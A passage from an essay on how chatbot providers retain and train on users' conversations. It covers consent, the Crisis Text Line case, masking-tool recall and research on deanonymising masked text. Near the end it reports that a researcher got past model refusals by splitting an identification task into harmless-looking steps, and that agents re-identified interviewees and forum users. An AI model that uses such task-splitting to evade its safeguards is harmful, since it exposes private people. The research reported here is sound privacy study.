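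These are maximum periods, with exceptions for legal duties, disputes and action against breaches of Anthropic's rules. Anthropic says that deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but doesn't explain how this applies to chats its systems have already flagged. If it covers those chats too, users could partly avoid the safety exception by deleting them. Otherwise, Nora could delete the conversation from her history and Anthropic could still train on it.

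From March 2028 to March 2033, Anthropic might hold a classifier score indicating that Nora had probably broken its rules, but not the conversation itself. A score reveals much less than the text, and a company may need old scores to recognise repeat offenders. But if the classifier was wrong, Nora could no longer use what she wrote to prove it.

These longer periods may not apply to her message. They cover chats flagged "as violating our Usage Policy", whereas the training exception covers chats flagged "for safety review". A confession of self-harm might need review without breaking any rule. The two phrases may refer to the same system, but they could also mean that Anthropic can train on some chats it has no stated reason to keep for two years.

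OpenAI gives fewer numbers. It may keep a deleted chat longer for security reasons, but it sets no time limit. Its main example of such a reason is that it has banned the content or the account, which is a higher threshold than an automated flag. A court order can also override a provider's retention promises. In 2025, during OpenAI's dispute with The New York Times, a court ordered the company to keep chats that users had deleted.

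### The 30-day rule for business customers

Business customers can often negotiate terms that individuals can't, such as zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store prompts and replies after processing them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew this option for its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5, and required 30-day storage instead. The June version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* applied this rule on every platform that offered the two models.

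Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 overrode any zero-retention agreement for that traffic. Customers could refuse only by staying with older models, which kept their existing terms. They could limit the effect by turning on storage in only one workspace. For customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the stored data stayed with that service.

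Customers had to exercise even this limited choice with some care. InfoQ (2026) described how a company could block storage in all its Amazon accounts except approved ones. On 12 June, three days after the models became available on Amazon, the company announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw them from all users, citing a US export control directive. Data sharing stayed on for customers who had agreed to it to use the models, and InfoQ advised them to restore their old setting.

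Anthropic promises to record each time a person reads the stored data, in a log that reviewers can't alter. It deletes the data after 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and for data that needs further investigation. One of its pages describes the investigation exception as covering data subject to "a safety investigation", while another describes it as covering anything its automated systems have flagged. The second version could cover much more, since many flagged conversations are never investigated. That page sets no time limit for keeping flagged data.

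Anthropic promised in its June announcement, quoted in the forum thread by lebovic, not to train new Claude models on the stored data. That rules out refusal training for a new Claude, but doesn't clearly rule out training a separate safety classifier. The current help page doesn't mention training. A business that wants to prevent both uses would need to check that its contract does so.

The promise probably doesn't help people with personal accounts. Anthropic now says the rule doesn't affect consumer plans, because the company already stored those conversations, though the June announcement referred to all traffic on these models, which could be read to include consumer chats. If consumer plans are unaffected, the usual terms still apply to a consumer's chat with Fable, including training by default and the safety exception.

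Anthropic relaxed the rule on 1 September 2026, when it released Fable 5.1. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* explains that under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers keep the data in their own cloud storage and decide how long to hold it, while Anthropic's systems can still check it for misuse. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that this can protect customers as well as zero retention does. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced its own way of checking for misuse without keeping customers' prompts.

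CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to pressure from business customers. The headline overstates the change, because the current help page still requires 30 days' storage for customers with zero-retention agreements unless Anthropic has told them they are eligible for the new arrangement. Still, those customers obtained a real concession within three months. The concession also weakens the argument that a provider must store conversations centrally to detect misuse, at least where the customer can run its own storage. People with personal accounts have no such storage and little bargaining power.

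## Whether users' agreement counts as consent, and whether safety can override a refusal

A company's terms can permit it to train on Nora's message even if she never consented in a sense that an ethicist would accept. The usual standard for consent comes from medical research. The Belmont Report, which a US government commission published in 1979 after a series of abusive experiments, requires that people receive the relevant information, understand it and agree voluntarily. US research rules add that participants may withdraw at any time. Guidance on website privacy settings similarly calls for a clear act of opting in, choices that are equally easy to make and a simple way to withdraw, according to *ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025).

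Neither a preset training switch nor a safety exception meets this standard, though the exception falls much further short.

### The preset switch

Many users don't know the basic facts about how companies use their chats. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 UK adults in mid-2024 who used chatbots at least once a week. About 54% didn't know that companies could train on their chats, and another 10% believed that companies didn't. Only 14% knew that they could opt out. Two years later, DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults found that 53% didn't know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. DuckDuckGo sells a rival private service and its sample included people who don't use AI, but its result is close to the UK one.

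Longer privacy policies probably wouldn't help. The Stanford HAI comparison already covered 28 lengthy documents for six developers. In *90% of people don’t trust AI with their data*, a 2026 survey by the security company Malwarebytes, 48% of people said they read privacy policies, and some of them probably overstated it. In *What Users Ask, Policies Miss*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 4,994 privacy concerns from Reddit discussions of five providers with the providers' policies. They classed 41% of the 3,137 gaps they found as a lack of awareness among users rather than a fault in what the policy covered.

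People who find the training opt-out may still not understand it. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, recruited 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. Each participant rated how four of nine privacy controls would affect their willingness to use a chatbot and their sense of protection. The training opt-out ranked last for protection and second to last for willingness. Some participants couldn't tell whether training would change only their own chatbot or everyone's. The researchers had excluded anyone who failed two or more checks on what the controls meant, so careless reading doesn't explain much of this confusion.

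For some participants, the switch was the first sign that a company might train on their conversations. The analysis suggests that many had been using chatbots without the information that consent requires. It compared the switch with a delete button, so it doesn't show that people would feel safer with no switch.

When a switch is preset, it is also hard to tell whether users who leave it alone agree with the setting. Of the participants who rated the training opt-out, 14% had used one for emotional conversations, compared with 46% for deleting a conversation. The other 86% were not necessarily content with training. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 58% of people were uncomfortable with companies training on their chats. Some users can't easily refuse. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), the paper behind the Stanford comparison, found no clear way to opt out at Google or Meta.

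Defaults also complicate refusals by website owners, who can signal that AI companies may not train on their pages. Some hosting companies switch this signal on for them. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) attributes between 15% and 78% of these opt-outs to such defaults, and describes it as legally unsettled whether a default counts as the owner's decision. An AI developer that dismisses websites' preset opt-outs as meaningless can hardly treat a chatbot user's preset opt-in as consent. The paper also describes a better design, in which the company asks during sign-up and records the answer. A chatbot provider could do the same, with neither answer preselected.

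Users can only partly withdraw consent, because opting out doesn't change models that have already been trained and users can't check that a company has deleted its copy of their conversations. One person interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) wanted an outside body to verify deletion before trusting it. In the study by Kwesi and colleagues, 59 of the 354 participants doubted that any control gave real protection.

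Despite these problems, a user who has read a clear notice and deliberately left the training setting on has come close to consenting. But a provider that relies on a safety exception needs a justification other than consent. Anthropic left the exception out of its notices to users, its terms don't define a flag, and the exception applies precisely when the user has said no.

### Nora's message in its context

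Another way to judge the use is by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A doctor may pass a patient's diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. The theory describes each flow by five features, and a change in any of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

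| Feature | When Nora asks for help | When her message trains a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Type of information | Self-harm and a brother's alcoholism | The same, with names masked and a label added |
| Person it concerns | Nora and Daniel | Nora and Daniel, though perhaps harder to identify |
| Sender | Nora | The provider |
| Recipient | A chatbot, as far as she is aware | Engineers, possibly annotators, and the filter |
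| Terms of the exchange | She wants a reply | The provider relies on a default or a safety exception |

Almost everything changes except the subject matter. Whether that breaks a norm depends on what kind of setting a chatbot is, which people haven't agreed on. One participant in the study by Kwesi and colleagues compared being able to delete conversations to "a locked diary", which nobody else should learn from. A therapist, however, may discuss a disguised case with colleagues to treat the next patient better. If Nora's conversation resembles therapy, some learning from it could be acceptable, although therapists have professional duties that chatbot companies don't.

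*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users, of whom 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, participants doubted that their chats would stay private, scoring 40 on a scale where 50 was neutral. Many confided anyway, and about a quarter had used ChatGPT for mental health support. Users who expect a company to share their chats can still object when it does.

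Each participant then judged 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers varied the recipient, its location, the purpose, the topic, whether the user had agreed to the sharing or known about it, and whether names and other personal details remained. Across 9,000 judgments, the average rating for appropriateness was 37.6 out of 100. Ratings fell by about 4 points when users weren't told about the collection, by 2 when personal details were left in, and by 1.4 when the conversations weren't anonymised. The purpose made no detectable difference, and participants were no happier about sharing conversations to study the risks of AI than for advertising.

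This suggests that providers can't rely on the word "safety" to win people over. Even prior consent and full anonymisation did little, since a baseline scenario with all these protections had a rating of only 41 in the researchers' model. Telling people about the collection worked about as well as asking them first. But every scenario involved sharing conversations with an organisation, and none described a provider training its own filter to recognise people in crisis. Participants also read 30 similar paragraphs in a row, which may have made them pay less attention to the purpose.

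Nissenbaum's theory allows a new flow of information to override existing norms if it serves the purposes of the setting better, so opinion and custom aren't decisive. There is a reasonable case that using someone's message to train a filter meets this condition if the filter gets the next person to a helpline sooner. The case is weaker if the provider uses the same message to train a system for closing accounts, and weaker still if a stranger has to read it first.

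### The case for overriding a refusal

The best argument for a safety exception is that the people whose conversations a misuse classifier most needs have the most reason to opt out. Suppose again that 100 out of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and that 30% of ordinary users and 80% of misusers refuse training. If each group's conversations disappear in the same proportions, the provider keeps 20 harmful conversations and 69,930 harmless ones. The harmful share of what remains is

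20 / (20 + 69,930) ≈ 0.03%

A fresh sample of 100,000 conversations from people who allow training would therefore contain about 29 harmful ones instead of 100. For rare harms, the general formula is approximately

new share = old share × (1 − m) / (1 − u)

where m is the fraction of misusers who opt out and u is the fraction of ordinary users who do. If both groups opt out at the same rate, the share doesn't change.

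A large provider could make up for the examples lost to refusals by searching about 350,000 permitted conversations instead of 100,000. The more serious problem is that misusers who leave training on are probably the careless ones, so a classifier trained on their conversations may learn little about skilled attackers. There is also a fairness argument for overriding refusals, since everyone benefits if a filter stops someone from getting help with a weapon, including users who refused to contribute their conversations.

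The reasoning holds, but it depends on opt-out rates that nobody has published. The survey by Grosse and Ebert gives some reason to doubt that misusers opt out so heavily. A quarter of regular users had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. Their reasons were, about equally often, entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and finding specific information. Most of these people are hardly trying to hide what they do. But people who rated themselves as more skilled with chatbots were more likely to have tried, and they may also be more likely to know about the opt-out. If 14% of ordinary users and 30% of misusers refused training, the harmful share would fall only to about 0.08%.

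A provider can still score and block a misuser's conversations after the person opts out of training, so respecting the refusal risks only a weaker classifier in future. For weapons, Anthropic has reduced that risk by training on invented examples.

None of this gives a provider a reason to override Nora's refusal. She isn't trying to evade a classifier, and people in crisis may opt out because they are ashamed or afraid. Leaving out their messages could make a crisis filter worse for people like them. That would be a real loss, but the argument for using their messages anyway has to rest on a duty to help others.

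In 2013 the bioethicist Ruth Faden and her colleagues proposed such a duty in medicine. They argued that patients should contribute to health systems that learn from their care, since patients benefit from what the system learned from others. Nora may likewise have received a helpline number because of what someone else wrote to the chatbot. But the medical proposal also places duties on doctors and hospitals, including respect for patients' rights, and assumes that learning serves patients. A chatbot company decides for itself what to learn and sells the resulting product. One participant in the study by Kwesi and colleagues objected to "giving out valuable data for free". Even if Nora has a duty to contribute, it doesn't follow that the company may use her conversations without asking, just as a duty to give to charity doesn't entitle charities to take money from people's accounts.

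### What research ethics permits

Medical and social researchers sometimes use people's records without consent, and a chatbot provider might cite this as a precedent. In the United States, a review board independent of the research team can waive consent. CSUSM's *Waiver Regulations*, a university's copy of an older version of the federal rule, lists four conditions for a waiver. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, it must be impracticable to do the research without the waiver, and participants must receive relevant information afterwards where appropriate.

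Training on Nora's message might meet the first condition if the provider masked it well and few people read it, but it would have difficulty meeting the others. Nora used a setting that the provider said would let her refuse, so ignoring her choice affects her rights. The provider can also ask permission with a button, unlike a researcher studying thirty-year-old hospital records, who may have no way to reach the patients. And providers don't usually tell users afterwards that their conversations were added to a training set.

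More fundamentally, the comparison fails because a waiver normally covers people whom nobody has asked, while a safety exception covers people who have said no. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for informed consent* (2019) allows researchers to seek "broad consent" for storing identifiable records and using them in later studies. If someone refuses broad consent, a board can't waive consent for those uses. Similarly, the Government of Canada's *TCPS 2* (2022), the national policy on research ethics, lets researchers reuse identifiable information without consent only if they comply with any preferences that people are known to have expressed.

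These rules don't bind a company that trains a classifier with its own money and data, and they are less strict about records that no longer identify anyone. But they are the most developed standards for using personal records without consent, and they give little support for overriding a refusal. European law has a separate test for when a company may keep using someone's data after they object.

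### Crisis Text Line and Loris

The closest real precedent involves Crisis Text Line, a charity launched in the United States in 2013 that lets people in distress exchange text messages with trained volunteers. It stored the conversations because one volunteer might need to take over from another and people sometimes returned days later. Over the next few years it found more and more uses for the conversations.

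The technology researcher danah boyd (2022), a founding member of the charity's board, described these decisions in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*. The charity first used past conversations to improve volunteers' training. It then used them to build an algorithm that picked out the people at greatest physical risk when too many people texted at once. It also gave outside researchers controlled access to conversations with identifying details removed. The terms of service allowed all of this, but boyd knew that people in crisis didn't read them, and wrote that "A ToS is not consent".

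She nevertheless defended using people's data without explicit consent to train volunteers and sort messages. She thought that refusing to learn from one person's crisis would itself have been unethical when the lessons could help save the next person. People could delete their data by texting a codeword, and volunteers learned to explain this to anyone who asked. She took the objections seriously, and her argument is probably the best available defence of using Nora's message.

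Timothy Reierson (2024), in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”*, quotes the charity's 2016 promise to researchers that there would be "no commercial use. Never ever ever". By 29 July 2017, the promise had disappeared from the charity's website. A for-profit company called Loris.ai was founded that November, and the same person ran both organisations. In January 2018, Loris received a licence to use the conversations with identifying details removed. It planned to use them to build customer service software.

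Crisis Text Line owned part of Loris and hoped its success might help fund the charity. According to boyd, the board had turned down other groups that wanted to buy the data outright. She voted for Loris for a different reason, hoping that teaching more people to handle distress would reduce the need for a crisis line. She later wrote that she would have voted against it had she known what she knew by 2022.

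The charity had disclosed the arrangement on its blog in March 2018, as Truth or Fiction points out. But few of the people texting would have seen that post, and some of the charity's own advisers apparently hadn't either. According to Reierson, one member of its data ethics committee said Crisis Text Line had not told the committee about its role in creating Loris.

Politico reported the story on 28 January 2022. The charity first defended itself by saying that it had anonymised the data, and cited earlier praise from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group. EPIC (2022) replied that it had praised the sharing of data with academic researchers, and that nobody had mentioned Loris. It argued that no method of removing personal details and no clause in the terms could make it ethical to exploit people's worst moments for profit.

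By 31 January Crisis Text Line had ended the arrangement. In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, the charity said that it had asked Loris to delete the data, that Loris hadn't accessed any since the beginning of 2020, and that the charity would look for better ways to obtain consent "without creating barriers" to reaching a volunteer. In March Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the charity's consent practices.

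The two sides still disagree about some of the facts. Reierson, a former volunteer, argues that volunteers never consented to research on their own words in these conversations. In *Response From Crisis Text Line*, published in January 2025, the charity's chief executive, Dena Trujillo, replied that volunteers had always had to accept a policy that disclosed research. She added that Loris didn't exist during the academic pilot programme, that the charity never made money from the relationship, and that a review board has overseen its in-house research since 2023. Trujillo disclosed that she had previously worked for an investor in Loris.

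Training a crisis filter is much closer to training the charity's sorting algorithm than to building Loris's software. EPIC objected to the commercial purpose, not to every use of the conversations. That objection is somewhat at odds with the finding by Tran and colleagues that purpose makes no difference, but people may care more about purpose when they hear about a real company than when they rate invented scenarios. Chatbot providers can't separate safety uses from commercial ones as cleanly as a charity could have, because a better crisis filter also makes a commercial product safer to sell.

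### Limits on a safety exception

Most flagged users have broken no rule, so a provider could override refusals only for conversations that a reviewer has confirmed as serious misuse. In the earlier example, the classifier flags 90 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones. With opt-out rates of 80% for the harmful conversations and 30% for the harmless ones, people who refused training wrote 72 of the harmful conversations and about 300 of the harmless ones. Under this rule, the provider could still train on all 72. It wouldn't need the 300, because it could learn about the classifier's mistakes from the roughly 700 harmless flagged conversations whose writers allowed training.

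Somebody would still have to read the 300 to find the 72. The provider could avoid this extra intrusion by using only conversations that staff had already reviewed for another reason, such as deciding whether to close an account. It would lose some examples, but nobody would have to read an innocent person's messages just to look for training data.

The meaning of "safety" can also expand over time. Crisis Text Line went from using its data to train volunteers to using it for customer service software in a few years, and the people involved thought each step served its mission. Anthropic's exception already extends to "AI safety research". A provider could instead name the harms and systems covered, such as classifiers that detect attempts to build weapons, and rule out training the chatbot itself. Any later addition would apply only to conversations that take place after the provider notifies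 users.

University researchers need approval from a board that can stop a study, but a chatbot provider can approve its own exception. A committee won't help much if the company can withhold information from it. Crisis Text Line's ethics committee reported to the charity's chief data scientist, so it had little chance of restraining how the charity used data. An effective board would need to see every use of conversations from people who had opted out, have the power to stop it, and report to someone other than the team that wants the data. It could also publish the number of conversations involved each year, which users can't find out now.

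The most serious worry is that people will stop asking for help. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* asks whether readers would keep texting a crisis line after learning that their conversation would help build a customer service product. Carr feared that the data-sharing scandal would also damage trust in other crisis services (The Hedgehog Review, 2022). The evidence for both effects is only indirect. Pew Research Center (2026) found that privacy was a common reason US adults gave for never using chatbots, but that doesn't show how many people in crisis stay silent because of it.

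The possible harm is grave enough to justify leaving crisis conversations out of a safety exception, and the misuse argument doesn't apply to them. Asking for permission at the start would be a mistake, since even a login can put off someone who is depressed, as one participant told Kwesi and colleagues. A provider could instead ask some days later, when Nora has had time to recover, and treat silence as a refusal. It would get fewer examples, and probably too few from people who were still unwell, but the agreement it did get would be much closer to consent.

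A narrow exception for confirmed, serious misuse seems defensible even without consent, and these limits would allow it. They would rule out a general right to train on whatever an automated system has flagged.

### People who never used the chatbot

Even perfect consent from Nora wouldn't cover Daniel. He has no account, no training switch and no reason to suspect that a company holds a description of his treatment for alcoholism. This problem will be common in crisis conversations, because distress often involves other people. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 21% of users had discussed personal relationships with ChatGPT.

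Nora did nothing wrong by mentioning Daniel. People need to talk about their families when they ask for help, and a rule against it would silence many who most need to speak. Contextual integrity explains why it can be acceptable for her to tell a friend but not for a company to reuse what she said. Daniel might accept his sister confiding in someone about living with him, but still object to strangers using the details to build a product.

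Unlike Daniel, the volunteers at Crisis Text Line had at least joined the service and accepted some policy, even if they dispute what it covered. Asking Daniel for permission might make things worse, since the provider would have to identify him and reveal that Nora had been talking about him. If Nora feared her brother, this could put her in danger.

Because consent can't work here, the provider has to protect Daniel through how it handles the text. It could exclude conversations with detailed information about other people, but that would remove many of the family crises that are most important for a filter to recognise. A better option is to have a model write a new example with the same warning signs but a different family, then discard the original. If developers keep the real message, Daniel's privacy depends almost entirely on how well they remove the details that identify him.

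## Removing identities from conversations

Nora's refusal may not count and Daniel can't refuse at all, so both depend on software that removes identifying details from her message. Privacy Filter, OpenAI's masking tool released in April 2026, finds most names and account numbers, but it can do very little about a story that only one person could tell. OpenAI itself uses a fine-tuned version, which has extra training for a particular purpose.

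### How Privacy Filter masks a message

Privacy Filter looks for eight kinds of identifier: names of private people, their addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, identifying dates such as birthdays, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. As OpenAI (2026) explains in the tool's model card, the filter splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and scores each token against 33 labels. One label marks text that isn't an identifier. The other 32 combine the eight kinds with four positions, because a token can begin an identifier, continue it, end it or be the whole of it:

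8 × 4 + 1 = 33

Suppose Nora had given the address as "14 Orchard Lane", and each word is one token. The correct labels are "begin address", "continue address" and "end address". But "orchard" is also an ordinary word, so its highest score might be for "not an identifier". If the software took the highest-scoring label for each token, it would leave "Orchard" in the text.

A second step, the decoder, corrects some of these mistakes. It rules out impossible sequences of labels, such as an address that begins and then breaks off, and picks the one with the best total score from the rest. Here it would probably choose the full address, since that means changing one low-confidence label instead of two high-confidence ones. The software then replaces the whole address with a placeholder.

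Developers can adjust the decoder to mask more readily, so that it misses fewer identifiers but removes more harmless text. A provider training a crisis classifier could probably accept this trade-off, because the classifier doesn't need names to recognise self-harm. But masking also removes some useful information. In OpenAI's example of a masked email, the sender and the recipient both become PRIVATE_PERSON. In a conversation about violence at home, identical placeholders could make it unclear who threatened whom.

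None of the eight categories covers illness, family relationships, jobs or events. OpenAI chose to focus on personal identifiers and often to keep context that isn't strongly linked to a person. That makes sense for training data, since Nora's message would be useless to a crisis classifier if the mention of self-harm were removed.

### How many identifiers it misses

A masking tool's recall is the share of identifiers it masks, and its precision is the share of masked text that was an identifier. Low precision means the tool masks text it should have kept, but recall matters more for privacy because missed identifiers leave people exposed.

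On its main benchmark, a large collection of artificial text in six European languages, Privacy Filter had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 94.0%. OpenAI scored each token separately, so masking "Daniel" but leaving "Marsh" would count as one success and one miss. The card's results by language appear to be scored by whole identifier, because their average F1 score matches the overall score for whole identifiers. Recall in these results ranges from 94% in Dutch to 97% in French.

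OpenAI also corrected errors in the benchmark, which raised precision to 96.8% and hardly changed recall. It mainly looked for genuine identifiers that the filter had found but the benchmark hadn't labelled. This method couldn't reveal identifiers that both had missed, so the true recall may be slightly lower than the published figure.

The results were much worse on SPY, a set of artificial medical consultations and legal questions. It is the closest of OpenAI's tests to a conversation like Nora's. Recall was 79.5%, partly because the dataset contains unusual account numbers. After OpenAI fine-tuned the filter on a tenth of the SPY training examples, recall rose to 96.0%.

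This improvement wouldn't necessarily help Daniel. SPY labels only the identifiers of the person asking the question, so a filter trained on it would tend to leave other people's names in place. A provider that wants to protect relatives has to fine-tune on examples that label their identifiers too.

The filter also depends heavily on context. OpenAI tested about 1,200 English examples in each of three forms: an identifier alone, one with a clue before it ("This is my home landline number") and one with a clue after it. Recall varied widely:

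| Kind of identifier | No clue | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 96% | 100% | 97% |
| Person's name | 89% | 99% | 96% |
| Phone number | 32% | 92% | 57% |
| Date | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| Address | 21% | 41% | 37% |
| All eight kinds | 58% | 86% | 71% |

Chat users often type a bare answer, such as a street name in reply to "Where are you now?" The chatbot's question would supply the clue that the answer is an address, if the developer runs the filter on the whole conversation rather than on each message separately. But the filter missed most addresses even when a clue preceded them, which is worrying for anyone who tells a crisis chatbot where they live.

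The filter gives less protection to people who write in some languages other than English. On artificial text in 13 languages outside the main benchmark, its recall ranged from 80% in Hausa to 93% in Portuguese. In a test on short sentences with a clue before the identifier, recall was about 72% in Turkish, Indonesian and Arabic. The card appears to give two English figures for this test, 86% and 96%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. OpenAI also warns that the filter is more likely to miss names that are rare in its training data, so people with those names may be easier to identify in a masked dataset.

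Long conversations cause another problem. In one test, a user explains that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, then gives the number much later. The filter missed more of these numbers the further they were from the explanation. OpenAI thinks the filter's training data contained too few such cases.

The card therefore describes the tool as "not an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee". For sensitive material such as medical text, OpenAI recommends keeping a way for people to review the results. Their review would catch some mistakes, but another person would then read the message. All these scores are for the released model, and the version OpenAI uses internally may do better on ChatGPT conversations.

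### The chance of at least one miss

A single missed identifier can be enough to reveal who wrote a conversation. If a tool has recall r and a conversation contains n identifiers, and if each miss is independent of the others, the chance that at least one identifier stays visible is

1 − rⁿ

For ten identifiers, the two recall figures give

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

1 − 0.795¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

At 98% recall, about 18% of such conversations would still contain an identifier, and at 79.5% recall, about 90% would. Nora's message has only two identifiers, Daniel's name and the street. The chance that at least one is missed is about 4% at 98% recall and 37% at 79.5%.

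The identifiers a removal tool misses probably aren't independent of each other. A tool that fails to recognise an unusual surname once will often fail each time it appears. For the same number of misses, fewer conversations would then contain an exposed identifier, but those conversations would contain more of them. The people exposed would also tend to have unusual names, which makes them the easiest to look up.

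The formula also treats every identifier as equally revealing. A first name left in a conversation about homework may harm nobody, while an email address left beside a confession immediately identifies the writer. Developers could set a stricter threshold for the most revealing kinds of identifier, or discard any conversation that originally contained many identifiers. Discarding conversations would lose some training examples, but they would be the ones most likely to have a leftover identifier.

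### Sensitive details in masked conversations

Masking can leave personal details in conversations. WildChat, the public collection of volunteered conversations, had already been masked with a rule-based tool when Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) examined it in *Trust No Bot*. They ran a second detector, made by Microsoft, on 5,000 English conversations, no more than one from each internet address. It found some kind of personal identifier in over 70% of the users' queries. The first tool had often missed details that weren't in a standard format.

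That figure overstates how many people someone could identify. Names of people and organisations made up most of the detections, and many of the names came from stories, where they may be fictional. The researchers discarded the detector's categories for passport and national identity numbers because most of the matches were wrong, although one of the supposed passport numbers was real.

Mireshghallah and colleagues also used GPT-4 to label sensitive topics, and checked 20 examples of each by hand. Almost 15% of the queries mentioned a sensitive topic that identifier detection doesn't cover, such as sexual preferences or drug use. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a drink, and the detector found nothing to mask. For many sensitive topics, the detector flagged something in fewer than half of the queries.

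*Trust No Bot* measures the personal details left in the text but not how often they identify the writer, because the researchers didn't try to identify anyone. WildChat's users also aren't typical, so ordinary logs could contain fewer sexual stories and more family problems.

Text can also reveal facts that the writer never states. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested this on 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and labelling eight traits, including age, location, occupation and income. They then gave the comments to nine language models and asked for the same traits. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess was correct 85.5% of the time.

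Next, Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser that removed the places, names, organisations, dates, ages and numbers it detected. GPT-4 still inferred location with about 55% accuracy, down from about 86%, using clues such as regional slang. For example, a person who mentions waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

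Masking helped most where people had stated a trait plainly. It reduced GPT-4's accuracy at identifying the easiest traits from 85% to 44%, but reduced its accuracy on the hardest only from 69% to 62%.

This attack assumed access to several comments by the same person, about eleven on average. The researchers chose discussion groups where people were likely to reveal such traits. They judged the correct answers themselves and could use web searches to support their judgments, but the users did not confirm them. A single chatbot message would usually reveal less than these profiles, but someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may reveal much more.

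GPT-4 inferred traits rather than names, but a few traits can be enough to identify someone. Latanya Sweeney calculated in an earlier study that postcode, date of birth and gender together were unique for 87% of people in the United States.

The same logic applies to a story. Suppose that a reader works out that Nora lives in a city of 300,000 people. One resident in 50 has a brother who has recently moved back in with a parent, one in 100 of those brothers is in treatment for alcoholism, and one in 60 of the residents who remain has started to self-harm again. These proportions are invented, but they show how quickly the number of possible writers shrinks:

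300,000 / (50 × 100 × 60) = 1

Privacy Filter would leave all three details in the text. Nora would be even easier to identify if she mentioned that she is the only midwife on a small island. That sentence contains no name, address or number, but everyone on the island would know who wrote it.

### Matching anonymous text to a person

Even when only one person fits a description, an attacker needs another source that connects the details to a name. Finding that source used to take a skilled investigator hours, but language models that can search the web have made it much easier.

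In December 2025, Anthropic published transcripts of an AI interviewer questioning 1,250 people, including 125 scientists, about how they used AI at work. It had redacted some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work, and used a language model with web search to link six of them to specific publications. This took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50 per transcript. Some of the publications were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee, while others narrowed the possibilities to a group of co-authors.

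Commercial models have safeguards that should make them refuse to identify people. Li bypassed these safeguards by dividing the work into steps that each looked harmless, such as finding papers that matched a description. Li alerted Anthropic the day after the release and suggested withdrawing the dataset at least temporarily. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

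Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, attacked the same dataset without splitting up the task. They chose 33 scientists who had talked about past research. Their system proposed names for 11, and the researchers judged nine of them correct. It refused or gave no answer for the other 22. Nobody could confirm the matches with the scientists, so the exact success rate is uncertain.

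Both attacks relied on the person having described work that was also on the public web. They show what can happen to a masked conversation about someone's research, but they may not apply to a conversation about Nora's brother's treatment, which has presumably never appeared in a journal.

To measure success more reliably, Lermen and colleagues used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they could check because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers used a language model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers from the information about each person, then asked an agent to identify them. It correctly identified 226, or 67%. When it named someone, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

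They also built a system for searching large numbers of accounts, which works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each person's writing into identifying details, such as interests and career history.
2. The system converts the summaries into lists of numbers and finds the accounts whose numbers are closest.
3. A language model compares the best candidates and chooses one or none.
4. The system ranks its guesses by confidence, so that the attacker can discard the doubtful ones.

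The researchers used this system to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they required 99% of its guesses to be right, it found 45.1% of the correct accounts. An older method, adapted from an attack on film ratings released by Netflix, found 0.1% under the same condition.

The system found a smaller share of matches as the pool grew, but the decline was slow. With a looser requirement of 90% precision, it found 68% of matches among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000. If that trend continued, it would find about 45% among a million.

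These tests favoured the attacker because every LinkedIn profile had a matching account in the pool, and people who link their forum account to their CV probably aren't trying hard to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates may be too high for typical users. They argue that the system's rate of wrong guesses should still hold elsewhere, so an attacker could trust the matches it makes.

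People are also much easier to identify when more of their text is available. In another test, the researchers split the activity of Reddit users who discussed films into two sets and tried to match them. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. One masked message from Nora would therefore be much safer than a year of her masked messages stored together. Separating her conversations from each other and from her account would give her some protection. Anthropic says it does this for conversations that users have rated.

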